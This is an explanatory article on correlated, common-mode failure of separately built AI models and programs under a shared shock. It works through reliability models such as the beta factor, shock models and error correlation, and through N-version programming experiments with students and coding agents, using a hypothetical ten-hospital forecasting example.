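# Common-mode failure of independently built AI systems under a shared shock

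## What it means for separate AI systems to fail together

Common-mode failure is an engineering term for several pieces of equipment failing in the same way because of one event. Engineers worry about it most where they have installed spares, since a spare that fails along with the original is no help. The same worry applies to AI systems built by different teams, because the teams mostly fit them to data from ordinary times. A *shared shock* is one event, such as a pandemic, a war or a market panic, that changes the conditions many systems work in at about the same time, and it could cause many of them to fail at once. The failures at issue are unintended errors, not misuse or the actions of AI systems that pursue goals of their own.

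In a hypothetical region, ten hospitals each have their own model for predicting admissions. When a patient arrives at the emergency department, the model uses their age, symptoms, vital signs and test results to estimate the probability that they will need a bed. Staff add up the probabilities to decide how many beds to open and how many nurses to call in. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* mentions a real model of this kind by Duckworth and colleagues. A different team built each of the ten models from that hospital's own records, and all ten have worked well for years. Then a new respiratory disease reaches the region. A model fails if its forecast is so far off that the hospital opens the wrong number of beds. How many of the ten fail in the first week, and does it help that separate teams built them?

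### Redundancy and independence

Redundancy means installing more components than a job needs, so that the job still gets done when one breaks. On an aircraft with three flight computers, two can outvote a faulty third. The benefit depends on the failures being independent, meaning that one failure does not change the chance of another.

On 11 March 2011 the Japanese nuclear plant Fukushima Daiichi had thirteen emergency diesel generators, one of them out for maintenance. An earthquake cut the plant's outside power and the other twelve all started, according to a fact-finding mission from the UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA. Within the hour a tsunami had disabled eleven of them. Nine were cooled by seawater, and the wave flooded much of the site and destroyed the seawater pumps at the intake. Two more were air-cooled, but water got into their electrical panels and cables. The last one, an air-cooled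 machine at Unit 6 with its air intakes above the flood, kept running. By five the next morning workers had finished a link that let it power Unit 5 as well, according to the US National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014). Twelve generators were ample protection against breakdowns that come one at a time, but very little against a wave that reached nearly all of them.

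Engineers have three increasingly narrow terms for systems failing together. *Joint failure* is several systems failing in the same period, for any reason. If a software update breaks one hospital's model on Monday and a mislabelled blood test throws off another's on Thursday, the joint failure is a coincidence. *Common-cause failure* is joint failure from a single cause. Electropedia's *common cause failures* (2015), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, adds that the items would otherwise be considered independent. *Common-mode failure* is common-cause failure in which the systems also fail in the same way. The Fukushima generators fit the common-cause definition well but the common-mode definition only partly, because the water disabled different parts of different machines.

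The term "common mode failure" has no settled definition, even within Electropedia. Its 2014 entry, *common mode failure*, takes its wording from the IAEA and requires a single cause, as does *Dependent Failure Analysis* in the British *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems*. Its 2024 entry, *common mode failures*, requires only that the items fail in the same mode, and the causes can differ. The stricter sense suits a shared shock better because the shock is the single cause.

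The distinction between common-cause and common-mode failure matters in practice for the hospitals. Suppose the pandemic makes five models predict too few admissions and five too many. That is a common-cause failure, but the hospitals that called in too many nurses can send some to the hospitals that called in too few. If all ten models predict too few, the failure is also common-mode, and no hospital has extra nurses to send.

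### What a shock does to a model

A model of this kind summarises past cases, which can be described by how often each input occurs, written P(x), and how likely each outcome is for a given input, written P(y|x). For the hospitals, x is the patient's record on arrival and y is whether the patient is admitted. *Distribution shift* is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use.

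In *covariate shift*, P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and tested on cartoons of them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. At the hospitals, covariate shift occurs because people with sprained ankles stay at home and many more frail, breathless 80-year-olds come in.

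This does not necessarily make the forecasts worse. Suppose 60% of such 80-year-olds have always needed a bed, and each model has enough past cases to estimate that rate accurately. On a normal day, ten arrive and the models forecast six beds. On a pandemic day, thirty arrive and the models correctly forecast eighteen. But if the new arrivals are of a kind that was rare in the old records, the models have little data on them, and their estimates may be poor even though the true relation between record and outcome has not changed.

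In *concept shift*, the same input now leads to a different outcome, so P(y|x) changes. For example, in past winters a 45-year-old with a fever and a cough nearly always had flu, and 5% of such patients needed a bed. With the new disease, half of them do. If forty arrive, the models forecast two beds, but the hospital needs twenty. The patients' records don't show the change, because on arrival these patients look just like last year's flu patients. More old records would not have helped, because they would only have made the 5% estimate more precise.

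*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) studies methods for estimating what share of a group belongs to a class, which is close to what the hospitals are doing. It calls concept shift the hardest type of dataset shift for any model that generalises from examples, because the change happens outside the learning procedure and there is "no possibility of behaving robustly to arbitrary changes" in the relation. This limit applies to arbitrary changes, so a team that guessed in advance how the relation might change could prepare for that change, but it could not make the guess from old data alone.

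Covariate shift and concept shift are harder to tell apart in clinical practice than in theory. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* gives the effect of COVID-19 on models of hospital occupancy as an example of concept shift (which it calls "concept drift"), but the change it describes is largely a move towards sicker patients, which sounds at least as much like covariate shift. A more fundamental problem is that the usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined when the training data and the data in use do not cover the same range of inputs, as *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows. For example, if a patient tests positive for a virus that was unknown a year earlier, the old data contain no P(y|x) for that patient to compare with the new one. The paper proposes a redefined measure that avoids this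 problem.

Most data shifts are local. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* followed several hospitals over some years and found that one had shifts in 2015, when the number of BNP tests (a blood test for heart failure) changed, and in 2018, when the number of D-dimer tests (for blood clots) changed. Two other hospitals upgraded their tests for troponin, a marker of heart damage, in the same month, and no data shift followed. So a change shared by several sites does not always disrupt their models. A pandemic is a much bigger change and reaches every site.

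### What "independently built" can mean

People call two AI systems independently built when different teams made them, or when the teams used different data, methods, or suppliers. Two systems can be independent in one of these senses and in none of the others.

The ten hospitals clearly have independent teams, but it is less clear that their data are independent. No patient record appears in two training sets, but all the records come from the same region and years, and none comes from a pandemic. The teams may well use the same methods, because teams with similar problems tend to pick similar tools. Several hospitals may also rent computing from the same company without having thought about it.

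*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) tested two of these senses against each other, using AI agents whose behaviour had to meet a stated contract. Two copies of one model failed together on 90% of the missions on which either failed. Using a different model for one of the pair weakened the association in all six comparisons. When the models already differed, using different vendors too brought no significant further reduction. For this kind of error, a buyer who wants an independent second opinion should check which model a product uses before checking the vendor. I would not extend the result to every kind of failure, because a server outage at one vendor can take down two different models from that vendor.

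*Monoculture* is the extreme opposite of independence. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) uses the word for a domain where one algorithm makes all the decisions. Separate products often have a common origin, so a looser sense is more useful here, in which many decision-makers rely on the same model or on models with shared parts. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a "component sharing hypothesis" that different organisations reject the same people because they use the same foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others adapt) or train on the same data.

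### Three routes to joint failure

**A shared part breaks.** Suppose six of the ten hospitals get their laboratory results through one online service, which collapses under the load in the first days of the pandemic. Their six models lose their inputs, though nothing is wrong with the models themselves. The same thing could happen on an ordinary day. NRC's *Item C-13*, an entry in the US nuclear regulator's list of safety issues, describes an older version of the problem, in which a plant uses the same sensors both to run the reactor and to protect it. Such failures are usually easy to notice because the screen goes blank or shows an error.

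**Separate models share a blind spot.** Here every part works and every model produces a forecast, but the forecasts are wrong in the same way. In the case of the flu-like patients, ten teams fitted ten models to years in which fever and cough rarely led to a hospital bed. A separate IAEA report, on digital control systems in nuclear plants, describes common-cause failure as a systematic fault, or several causally related ones, that a specific event triggers. The hospital case fits that description well: all ten models had the fault for years, but it did no harm until the pandemic triggered it. Checking one model against another doesn't protect against a fault they share. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) likewise argues that if the AI models that write, defend and test software have the same blind spots, the builder introduces a flaw that the defender misses and the tester never covers.

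**The models' reactions change the conditions other models face.** Suppose now that all ten forecasts accurately predict a shortage of nurses by Thursday. All ten hospitals book nurses from the same agency, which has enough for three. Or each hospital turns ambulances away to protect its own beds, and the others receive more patients than past records would have led anyone to expect. The forecasts were accurate, but the combined reactions made conditions worse for every hospital. Such feedback can also work in the other direction. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) studied a freight market in which language models act for shippers, and prices and capacities respond to the models' choices. Those choices were extremely similar on the first day, but how long they stayed similar depended on the market's institutions, not on the mix of models.

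In a *cascade*, by contrast, one system's failure causes the next. If one hospital's model misses the surge, that hospital fills up and sends its patients to a neighbour, which then fills up too. IADC Lexicon's *Common Cause Failure*, an entry in a drilling-industry glossary, reproduces an international standard that requires common-cause failures to be ones that "are not consequences of each other". A simple test is whether the neighbour would have been fine if the first hospital's model had worked. In a cascade it would have been, but with a shared blind spot its own model would have failed anyway. The ambulance case comes closest to a cascade, but the trouble there can start without any model failing first. A real crisis can contain all of these at once, and they need different remedies. Better barriers between hospitals can stop a cascade, but they don't correct an error that every model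 already has.

### Why failing at the same time does more harm

Suppose each hospital's model fails in one week out of a hundred. Over a hundred weeks the region can expect ten failures, whether they come scattered or together. Suppose also that a failure leaves a hospital 20 beds short, and that a hospital with a good forecast can lend three. If the failures come in ten different weeks, nine neighbours can offer 27 beds each time and every patient gets one. If all ten come in the same week, the region is 200 beds short and no hospital has any to lend. The number of failures is the same, and so is the average reliability of each model. (The figures are invented, but the pattern holds wherever systems cover for one another.)

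Each of the ten models serves its own hospital, but in practice they also work as informal backups for each other. Joint failure removes that backup and makes second opinions misleading. A bed manager who doubts the forecast may call a colleague across town, and if the colleague's model makes the same error, its equally low forecast will look like confirmation.

Outside help runs short for the same reason. The IAEA mission to Fukushima concluded that an external event can strike several plants, and several units at each plant, at the same time, so the response needs a much larger pool of trained people, equipment and outside support. According to the National Research Council, the emergency centre five kilometres from the Fukushima plant never had its full staff because of damaged roads and traffic, and all its telecommunications circuits were down except one satellite connection. Hospitals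 in a pandemic would have a similar problem, because every neighbour that might send nurses would be looking for nurses too.

The timing of failures also matters. A patient who needs a bed this week cannot use one that comes free next month, so a surplus in quiet weeks does not make up for a shortage in a bad one. Scattered failures also give warning. If one hospital's model goes wrong in March, the other nine hospitals can check theirs before April. If all ten models go wrong in the same week, the hospitals can still share a diagnosis and perhaps a repair, but only after the beds have run out.

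## Calculating the chance of joint failure

If failures are independent, the chance that several systems all fail is the product of their separate chances. Three copies of a component that each fail one time in a hundred would all fail 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 of the time, or once in a million. Each extra copy makes total failure a hundred times rarer, which is why redundancy looks so effective. But the multiplication only works if the failure of one copy gives no information about whether the others have failed. At Fukushima, the loss of one seawater-cooled generator's pump would have been good evidence that the others had lost theirs too.

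### The beta-factor model

The simplest correction is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975 for nuclear reliability work. In their Norwegian lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen call it perhaps the most commonly used approach across industries. The model splits a component's failures into those that affect only that component and those that affect all its copies at once. The *beta factor*, β, is the share that affects all of them.

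If the same three copies each have a failure chance of 0.01 and β is 0.1, a shared cause disables all three with probability 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a thousand. Each copy's remaining failure chance of 0.009 is independent, so the chance of all three failing independently is 0.009 cubed, which is less than one in a million. The total chance of joint failure is therefore about one in a thousand, a thousand times the figure from simple multiplication. Adding seven more copies would leave it at about one in a thousand. If each of the three copies failed a tenth as often and β stayed the same, joint failure would become ten times rarer, compared with a thousand times rarer if all failures were independent.

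Engineers estimate β from expert judgement, checklists or failure records. In Humphreys's 1987 checklist, an analyst grades eight features of a system, such as how far apart the copies are and how similar they are, and the scores add up to a β between 0.1% and 30%. The international safety standard IEC 61508 has a 37-question checklist that gives 0.5% to 5% for the unit that makes the decisions and 1% to 10% for sensors and end devices such as valves. Rausand and Lundteigen find its scores "a bit arbitrary". In the three-copy example, Humphreys's range gives a chance of joint failure from about 1 in 90,000, which is eleven times the figure for independent failures, to 3 in 1,000.

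One plant's records rarely contain enough multiple failures to estimate their rate directly. According to an IAEA guide to common-cause analysis, analysts usually pool events from many plants and judge what each event would have done at the plant they are studying. For US reactors, *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) gives a general figure of 2% for the share of failure events in a pair of components that hit both. That figure uses data from 1997 to 2015, and the equivalent for 1991 to 2005 was 4%. These are shares of events, whereas a beta factor is a share of component failures. At 2%, 98 of every 100 events break one component and 2 break both. That makes 102 component failures, 4 of them from shared events, so β is about 4%.

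The figure varies widely by cause. The highest share that Ma and Kvarfordt report is 15%, for extreme environmental stress that clogs travelling screens, the moving filters that keep debris out of a plant's cooling water. The same conversion gives a β of about 27%. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, sorted the US data by cause. Their starting estimates for environmental causes are two to three times the general ones, while those for faults inside the component are about half. A β for a shared shock is therefore better taken from the estimates for environmental causes, because a figure that mostly reflects worn parts would be too low.

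The beta-factor model also assumes that a shared cause always disables every copy, which experience often contradicts. One of the twelve generators that started at Fukushima kept running. A later model, the multiple beta-factor model, adds the chance that a third copy fails once two have failed. Its 2013 version sets that chance at 0.5, by expert judgement, which would halve the chance that all three copies fail from one in a thousand to one in two thousand. The chance that all six of six copies fail is 15% of the chance that both of two fail. Extra copies therefore help in this version, but far less than they would if failures were independent.

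### Shock models

Shock models describe the outside event itself. In 1967 the statisticians Albert Marshall and Ingram Olkin modeled components exposed to several streams of random shocks. With two components, A and B, one stream destroys A, another destroys B, and a third destroys both. The dependence between A and B comes entirely from the third stream. The model is very general, but it needs a separate rate for every possible group of components. Ten components need 1,023 rates, which is too many to estimate in practice.

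The binomial failure rate model, which Vesely proposed in 1977, has only three parameters. The first is the rate at which each component fails on its own. The second is ν, the rate at which shocks hit the whole group, and the third is p, the probability that a shock makes any given component fail, independently of the others. A shock can therefore disable some components and leave the rest working, unless p is 1, in which case every shock disables all of them, as in the beta-factor model.

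Rausand and Lundteigen give an example of a system with three safety channels that engineers test once a year. Each channel fails independently about once in 23 years. A shock occurs about once in 11 years and disables each channel with probability 0.2, so all three fail in 0.2³, or 0.8%, of shocks. If one working channel is enough, the chance that the system fails when it is needed is 3.7 in 10,000, and shocks account for about 94% of that. Yet shocks cause only two in seven of each channel's failures, so an engineer who examined the channels one at a time could easily conclude that shocks were a minor problem.

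The shock rate is the hardest number to estimate, because someone has to record every shock, including those in which nothing failed. The ten hospitals would have to log every unusual outbreak, heatwave and staff shortage, even when the models handled it well, and they have little reason to do so.

### The average-plus-variance identity

In the binomial model, the components fail independently once a shock has struck. They are linked because they all receive the same shock. The same reasoning works for any changing condition and leads to a short formula.

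Let s be the state of the world on a given day, such as "calm" or "pandemic", and let p(s) be the chance that a model fails in that state. Take two similar models, with the same p(s), and suppose that once the state is fixed their failures are independent. In state s, both fail with probability p(s)². To get the overall chance, average this over all states, each weighted by how often it occurs:

P(both fail) = average of p(s)²

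The variance of a quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Rearranging gives

P(both fail) = (average of p)² + variance of p

The first term is the result of simple multiplication, and the second is the correction. The correction is a variance, which cannot be negative, so two similar models always fail together at least as often as independence predicts. They fail together exactly that often only if the failure rate is the same in every state.

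For example, suppose half of all days are good days, when two models never fail, and half are bad days, when each independently fails 20% of the time. Both fail on 4% of bad days, which is 2% of all days. Each model's average failure rate is 10%, so multiplying the averages would give only 1%. The difference of one percentage point is the variance of the failure rate across days.

The derivation requires only that both models be more likely to fail on the same days. They don't have to share code, data or a supplier, or influence each other. If the two models are different, the correction is the covariance of their failure rates, which measures how far the rates rise and fall together across states. It can be negative if one model's rate tends to be low in states where the other's is high, and then the two are less likely to fail together than independence predicts.

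### Ten models in calm and crisis

Now give the ten hospital models some numbers. On a calm day each fails with probability 2%, and on a crisis day with probability 60%. Crisis fills 1% of days. Within each state the models fail independently. The average failure rate is

0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.60 = 0.0258

or 2.58%. An analyst who knew only this average and assumed independence would raise 0.0258 to the tenth power and put the chance of all ten failing on a given day at about 1.3 in 10¹⁶. That is once in roughly 20 trillion years.

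The correct calculation treats the states separately:

0.99 × 0.02¹⁰ + 0.01 × 0.60¹⁰ ≈ 0.00006

This is about 6 in 100,000, or one day in 45 years on average. The calm days contribute almost nothing to this chance. The analyst used exactly the right average failure rate, but the answer is too low by a factor of more than 400 billion.

A region would be in trouble long before all ten models failed, so it is worth asking how often most of them do. Six or more fail on 63% of crisis days, which makes 0.63% of all days, or a little over two days a year on average. Independence would predict one such day in about 48,000 years. (Crisis days tend to come in long runs, so a real region might see none for decades and then a great many within a few months.)

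The chance that two models both fail on a given day is the square of the average failure rate, 0.00067, plus the variance of that rate, which is 0.01 × 0.99 × (0.60 − 0.02)², or 0.00333. Both models therefore fail on 0.4% of days, six times as often as they would if their failures were independent, and the variance accounts for five-sixths of that 0.4%.

The *error correlation* of two models measures how strongly their errors rise and fall together across cases. Zero means no connection and 1 means that they always fail together. With each day scored as a failure or a success, the correlation here is the variance of the failure rate divided by the largest value it could take for that average:

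r = 0.00333 / (0.0258 × 0.9742) ≈ 0.13

Suppose a regulator tested the ten models over several years without a crisis. The failure rate would be 2% on every day, so its variance and the correlation between failures would both be zero. Apart from random noise, the regulator would find no sign of dependence, and more calm days would only make that finding look firmer. The finding would be accurate for calm days, when the models are independent, but it would contain no information about the 1% of days when a crisis occurs. The same caution applies to error correlations between language models measured on ordinary test questions.

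### The effective number of independent models

A common way to express a correlation is to ask how many truly independent models the group is worth. Suppose N models have errors of the same size, and every pair has correlation r. If the errors were independent, averaging them would divide their variance by N. With correlation, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (N − 1)r. The *effective number of independent models* is the number whose average would be equally noisy:

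N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

For the ten hospital models, the effective number of independent models is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.1325), or about 4.6, where 0.1325 is r, the correlation between two models' failures. Adding models raises this number slowly, and it can never exceed 1/r, which is about 7.5 here, even in a region with a thousand such models.

A health ministry that averages ten forecasts can use the effective number to work out how much random error will cancel out. It can't use that number to work out the chance that all ten models fail. Treating the group as 4.6 independent models gives 0.0258 to the power of 4.6, or about 6 in 100 million, which is a thousand times too low.

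The reason is that the effective number depends only on how pairs of models behave, averaged over all days. The noise of an average also depends only on pairs. The chance that all ten fail depends on the average of p(s)¹⁰, and the tenth power makes almost everything turn on how bad the worst days are. All three worlds in this table have the same average failure rate of 2.58%, the same correlation of 0.13 and the same effective number of 4.6:

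| Failure rate in calm | Failure rate in crisis | Share of days in crisis | Chance that all ten fail on a given day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 30% | 4.2% | 1 in 4 million |
| 2% | 60% | 1% | 1 in 16,500 |
| 2.2% | 100% | 0.35% | 1 in 290 |

The chances in the last column differ by a factor of about 14,000. Even someone who knew the correlation exactly, from data that included crises, could not tell which row applied.

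### Tail dependence

*Tail dependence* is the tendency of extreme values to occur together. To test two hospital models for it, an analyst takes the days on which the first model's forecast is among its worst 1% and counts how often the second model's forecast is also among its own worst 1%. For unrelated models, the share is 1%. The analyst then repeats the count for the worst 0.1%, the worst 0.01% and so on. If the share settles above zero, the models have tail dependence. If it shrinks towards zero, their very worst days are essentially separate.

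Ordinary correlation is a poor guide to the chance of joint failure. Two hospitals' forecasts might have uncorrelated errors of a few beds on most days, but both miss by eighty beds in a pandemic. Conversely, two errors with a correlation of 0.9 have no tail dependence if they follow the standard bell-curve model for a pair of quantities. A modeller who fits that model to the errors therefore assumes there is no tail dependence, whatever the data show.

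The ten-model example shows the same effect more simply, because each model either fails or doesn't. With no information about the other models, a given model has a 2.6% chance of having failed today. If one other model is known to have failed, the chance rises to 15%. With two it is 54%, and with three almost 60%. Each failure is evidence that today is a crisis day, and after two or three there is little doubt left. If failures were independent, the chance would stay at 2.6%. A bed manager who learns of two failures at other hospitals on the same morning therefore has good reason to distrust the local forecast, even if it looks normal.

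### If the crisis numbers are guesses

The 60% and the 1% are invented, and estimates for a real crisis might not be much better. Few crises occur while a model is in use, and the next one may not resemble the last. Data on common-cause failures is running short even in the nuclear industry, which has decades of careful records, and there is still less for software. Ma and colleagues report that US reactors had 32.8 common-cause events a year in 1997–2001 and only 3.3 a year in 2017–2020. That decline is good for safety but makes the estimates harder to update.

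The guesses can also be too pessimistic. An NRC report on its reactor risk models warns that uncertainty can lead analysts to overestimate common-cause failure and so distort decisions. One difficulty it discusses is failure across several reactor units. Ma and colleagues explain that the existing estimates come from events within single units, and that applying them across units may overstate the danger because the links between units are probably weaker. A β estimated from components side by side in one building may also be too high for models in ten different hospitals, unless the shock reaches them all equally.

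The useful response is to vary the guesses and see what moves. This table gives the chance that all ten models fail on a given day, with the calm failure rate held at 2%:

| Failure rate in crisis | Crisis on 0.1% of days | Crisis on 1% of days | Crisis on 5% of days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 in 170 million | 1 in 17 million | 1 in 3.4 million |
| 60% | 1 in 165,000 | 1 in 16,500 | 1 in 3,300 |
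| 90% | 1 in 2,900 | 1 in 290 | 1 in 57 |

If crises are five times as common, joint failure is five times as common, so a rough estimate of their frequency introduces only a limited error. The chance of total failure depends on the tenth power of the crisis failure rate, so tripling that rate from 30% to 90% multiplies the chance by 59,000. Anyone who quotes a figure for total failure should also state the crisis failure rate it assumes. The chance that six or more models fail is less sensitive to this rate. With crises on 1% of days, it rises from 0.05% of days at a crisis failure rate of 30% to 1% of days at 90%, a factor of about 21.

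The argument against assuming independence doesn't depend on getting these numbers right. Even in the mildest case in the table, where each model has a 30% chance of failing in a crisis and a crisis occurs on one day in a thousand, all ten models fail together about 500 million times as often as they would if they failed independently at their average rate.

Using a single failure rate for all crisis days understates the chance of joint failure if the rate varies between them. Suppose half of crisis days are mild, with a failure rate of 30%, and half are severe, with a rate of 90%. The average is still 60%, but the chance that all ten models fail is 29 times as high as it would be with a constant 60% rate. At the extreme, the models might all fail on exactly the same 60% of crisis days. All ten would then fail together on 0.6% of all days, about a hundred times the original figure. This is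 the most that crisis days can contribute when the average crisis failure rate is 60%.

The calm failure rate, which ordinary testing measures, has almost no effect on the chance of joint failure. If the ten teams cut it from 2% to 0.2%, they would prevent more than two-thirds of all the hospitals' failures, but the chance of all ten systems failing on the same day would still be 6 in 100,000.

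## Why separately written programs fail on the same inputs

The ten hospital models fail together because they all do worse in a crisis, even though ten separate teams built them. Software engineers met this problem decades ago, when they tried to use separate teams as a safety measure. A spare copy of a program doesn't protect against programming mistakes the way a spare pump protects against wear, because the copy has the same dormant faults, as the computer scientist Algirdas Avizienis pointed out. In the late 1970s, Avizienis and Liming Chen proposed *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. All the versions run on every input, and the system uses the answer that most of them give.

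Engineers soon put simple forms of the idea into service. Knight and Leveson describe two in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). The Airbus A310 had two separate programs for its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs around Gothenburg and turned the lights red when the programs' outputs differed. Some advocates argued that each version needed less testing because voting among the versions would catch its mistakes. One suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists. All this assumed that the teams' mistakes would be independent, which no experiment had properly tested.

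### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program for a simple anti-missile system. Each program read radar points, checked fifteen conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students had fifteen worked examples and instructions not to discuss the project. Each program then had to pass 200 random tests. Each got a different set, so that the tests would not filter out shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared each program's 241 outputs per input with those of a heavily tested reference program. Any discrepancy counted as a failure.

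Individually the programs were very good. Six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and the worst failed on just under 1%. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The actual number was 1,255:

| Programs failing on the same input | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
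|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | 551 | 343 | 242 | 73 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

The statistical test measures how many standard deviations separate the observed count from the one expected under independence. A result of 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level, and the result was 100.51. Programs written by teams in different places also failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed 2,297 times and one Irvine program failed 936 times, and they shared 325 of those failures, where about two would be expected by chance.

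About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. In one case, students had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. They tested whether the angle at one of the points was zero, but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and a second program fail 37 times, and the first failed on every input that the second failed on.

But programs with the same fault don't always fail on the same inputs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. That fault caused at least 71 failures in each of their programs, but it made two or more of them fail together on only eight inputs. Many other joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. Counting identical mistakes in the code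 is therefore a poor way to estimate how often a vote will fail.

### The objections

Avizienis and three former students argued that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They called the programming casual, the 200 tests too few and the problem too small. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the 200 tests were only an entry check, run after each author had tested the program. The programs also failed less often than those in the critics' own UCLA experiments for which failure rates had been published. On the size of the problem, one UCLA specification was 64 pages long and theirs was six, but the UCLA specification was longer largely because it prescribed algorithms, which gave the teams less room to differ.

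The critics also said that UCLA had found very few identical faults. But Knight and Leveson found no sign that anyone at UCLA had tested whether the failures were independent. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics ran that test on 20 programs from four universities, written using methods close to UCLA's. The group also rejected independence.

The objection that the programmers were students is harder to dismiss, although it also applies to the UCLA work. One participant with more than ten years of professional experience made mistakes that coincided with those of a student with none, but that is a single case. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they had studied.

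### Repeats with code written by AI

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to coding agents, which are language models set up to write, run and correct code. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs they requested, 48 passed the 200 tests and were then run on a million inputs. More than half of the 48 never failed, but two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

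The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle can contain them. Programs from different agent systems and in different languages made this mistake. Of the 158 pairs from different systems in which both programs failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weak points in the specification, though the circle mistake looks like an ordinary error in geometry. The models had also learned from overlapping text, so they were probably less independent of each other than the students were.

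Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, with twelve mostly small or older models and 224 programming-contest problems. The share of pairs of faulty programs that failed together significantly more often than expected by chance was 66% on ordinary inputs and 72% on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. Such an increase would be a concern in a shock, but it may be partly an artefact. Each problem had about twice as many edge-case tests as ordinary ones, and more tests make an overlap easier to detect.

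### Some inputs are harder for everyone

A year before the 1986 paper, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained mathematically, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, why programs written independently need not fail independently. For each input x, they define θ(x), which later writers call the *difficulty function*, as the probability that a program from a randomly chosen team fails on x.

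The average-plus-variance identity also applies to two teams working independently, with inputs in place of days and each input weighted by how often it arrives. The correction is now the variance of the difficulty, so the two programs fail independently only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. In one of their examples, a single version fails on two in 10,000 inputs and the designer wants a majority vote to fail less than once in a billion. This would take five versions if failures were independent, but it takes seventeen because difficulty varies.

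Suppose several teams each write a program that calculates drug doses from the same published protocol. For 99% of patients the calculation is easy, and each program has a 1% chance of getting it wrong. The other 1% have failing kidneys, so several rules apply at once, and each program has a 30% chance of getting the dose wrong. Then a new disease damages many patients' kidneys, and these hard cases rise to 40% of the total, although the programs and the protocol haven't changed.

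| | Ordinary times | During the shock |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hard patients | 1% | 40% |
| One program fails | 1.3% | 12.6% |
| Two programs both fail | 0.10% | 3.6% |
| The same, if failures were independent | 0.017% | 1.6% |
| A majority of three programs fails | 0.25% | 8.7% |

During the shock, each program fails ten times as often, and two programs fail together 36 times as often. A vote among three programs cuts the failure rate by a factor of five in ordinary times but by less than 1.5 during the shock. Yet joint failure moves closer to the rate expected if the programs failed independently, from six times that rate to a little over twice. If every patient were hard, the programs would fail independently, each on 30% of patients and both on 9%. So a finding of independence during a crisis would not be reassuring.

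When an input's difficulty, the share of programs that would fail on it, exceeds 50%, majority voting is less reliable than a single program. At 60% difficulty, a majority of three programs fails 65% of the time, and adding more versions pushes the figure towards 100%. Eckhardt and Lee also assume that the mix of inputs stays constant. A shared shock changes that mix, so a failure rate measured in calm years no longer applies, even if the programs haven't changed.

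Data from the NASA programs suggest that stress does not always make a vote less useful. In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) reanalysed results from six operating conditions, some with simulated sensor failures. Between the mildest condition and the harshest, the average failure rate of a single version rose from 0.004% to 2.9%, and that of a three-version vote rose from 0.002% to 0.24%. The vote therefore failed about half as often as a single version in the mildest condition, but only about a twelfth as often in the harshest. The 0.24% rate is close to what would be expected if the three versions failed independently, each 2.9% of the time. The simulated sensor failures seem to have exposed different weaknesses in different programs, whereas the kidney disease in the example exposes the same weakness in all of them.

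### Forcing teams to work differently

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, the teams differ only by chance. Littlewood and Miller (1989) studied *forced diversity*, in which a manager makes the teams use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function. For a program from method A and one from method B, the correction is the covariance of the two difficulties. This covariance can be negative, in which case the programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

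Suppose the dosing programs now face two kinds of hard patient, those with failing kidneys and newborn babies, each 1% of the total. Programs written with method A fail on 30% of the kidney patients and 1% of everyone else, while programs written with method B fail on 30% of the newborns and 1% of everyone else. Any single program still fails on 1.3% of patients. Two programs from the same method both fail on 0.10% of patients. If one program comes from each method, both fail on 0.0158%, slightly below the 0.0166% expected if they failed independently. If kidney patients then rise to 40% of the total, with newborns still at 1%, one program from each method both fail on 0.13% of patients, compared with 3.6% for two programs from method A.

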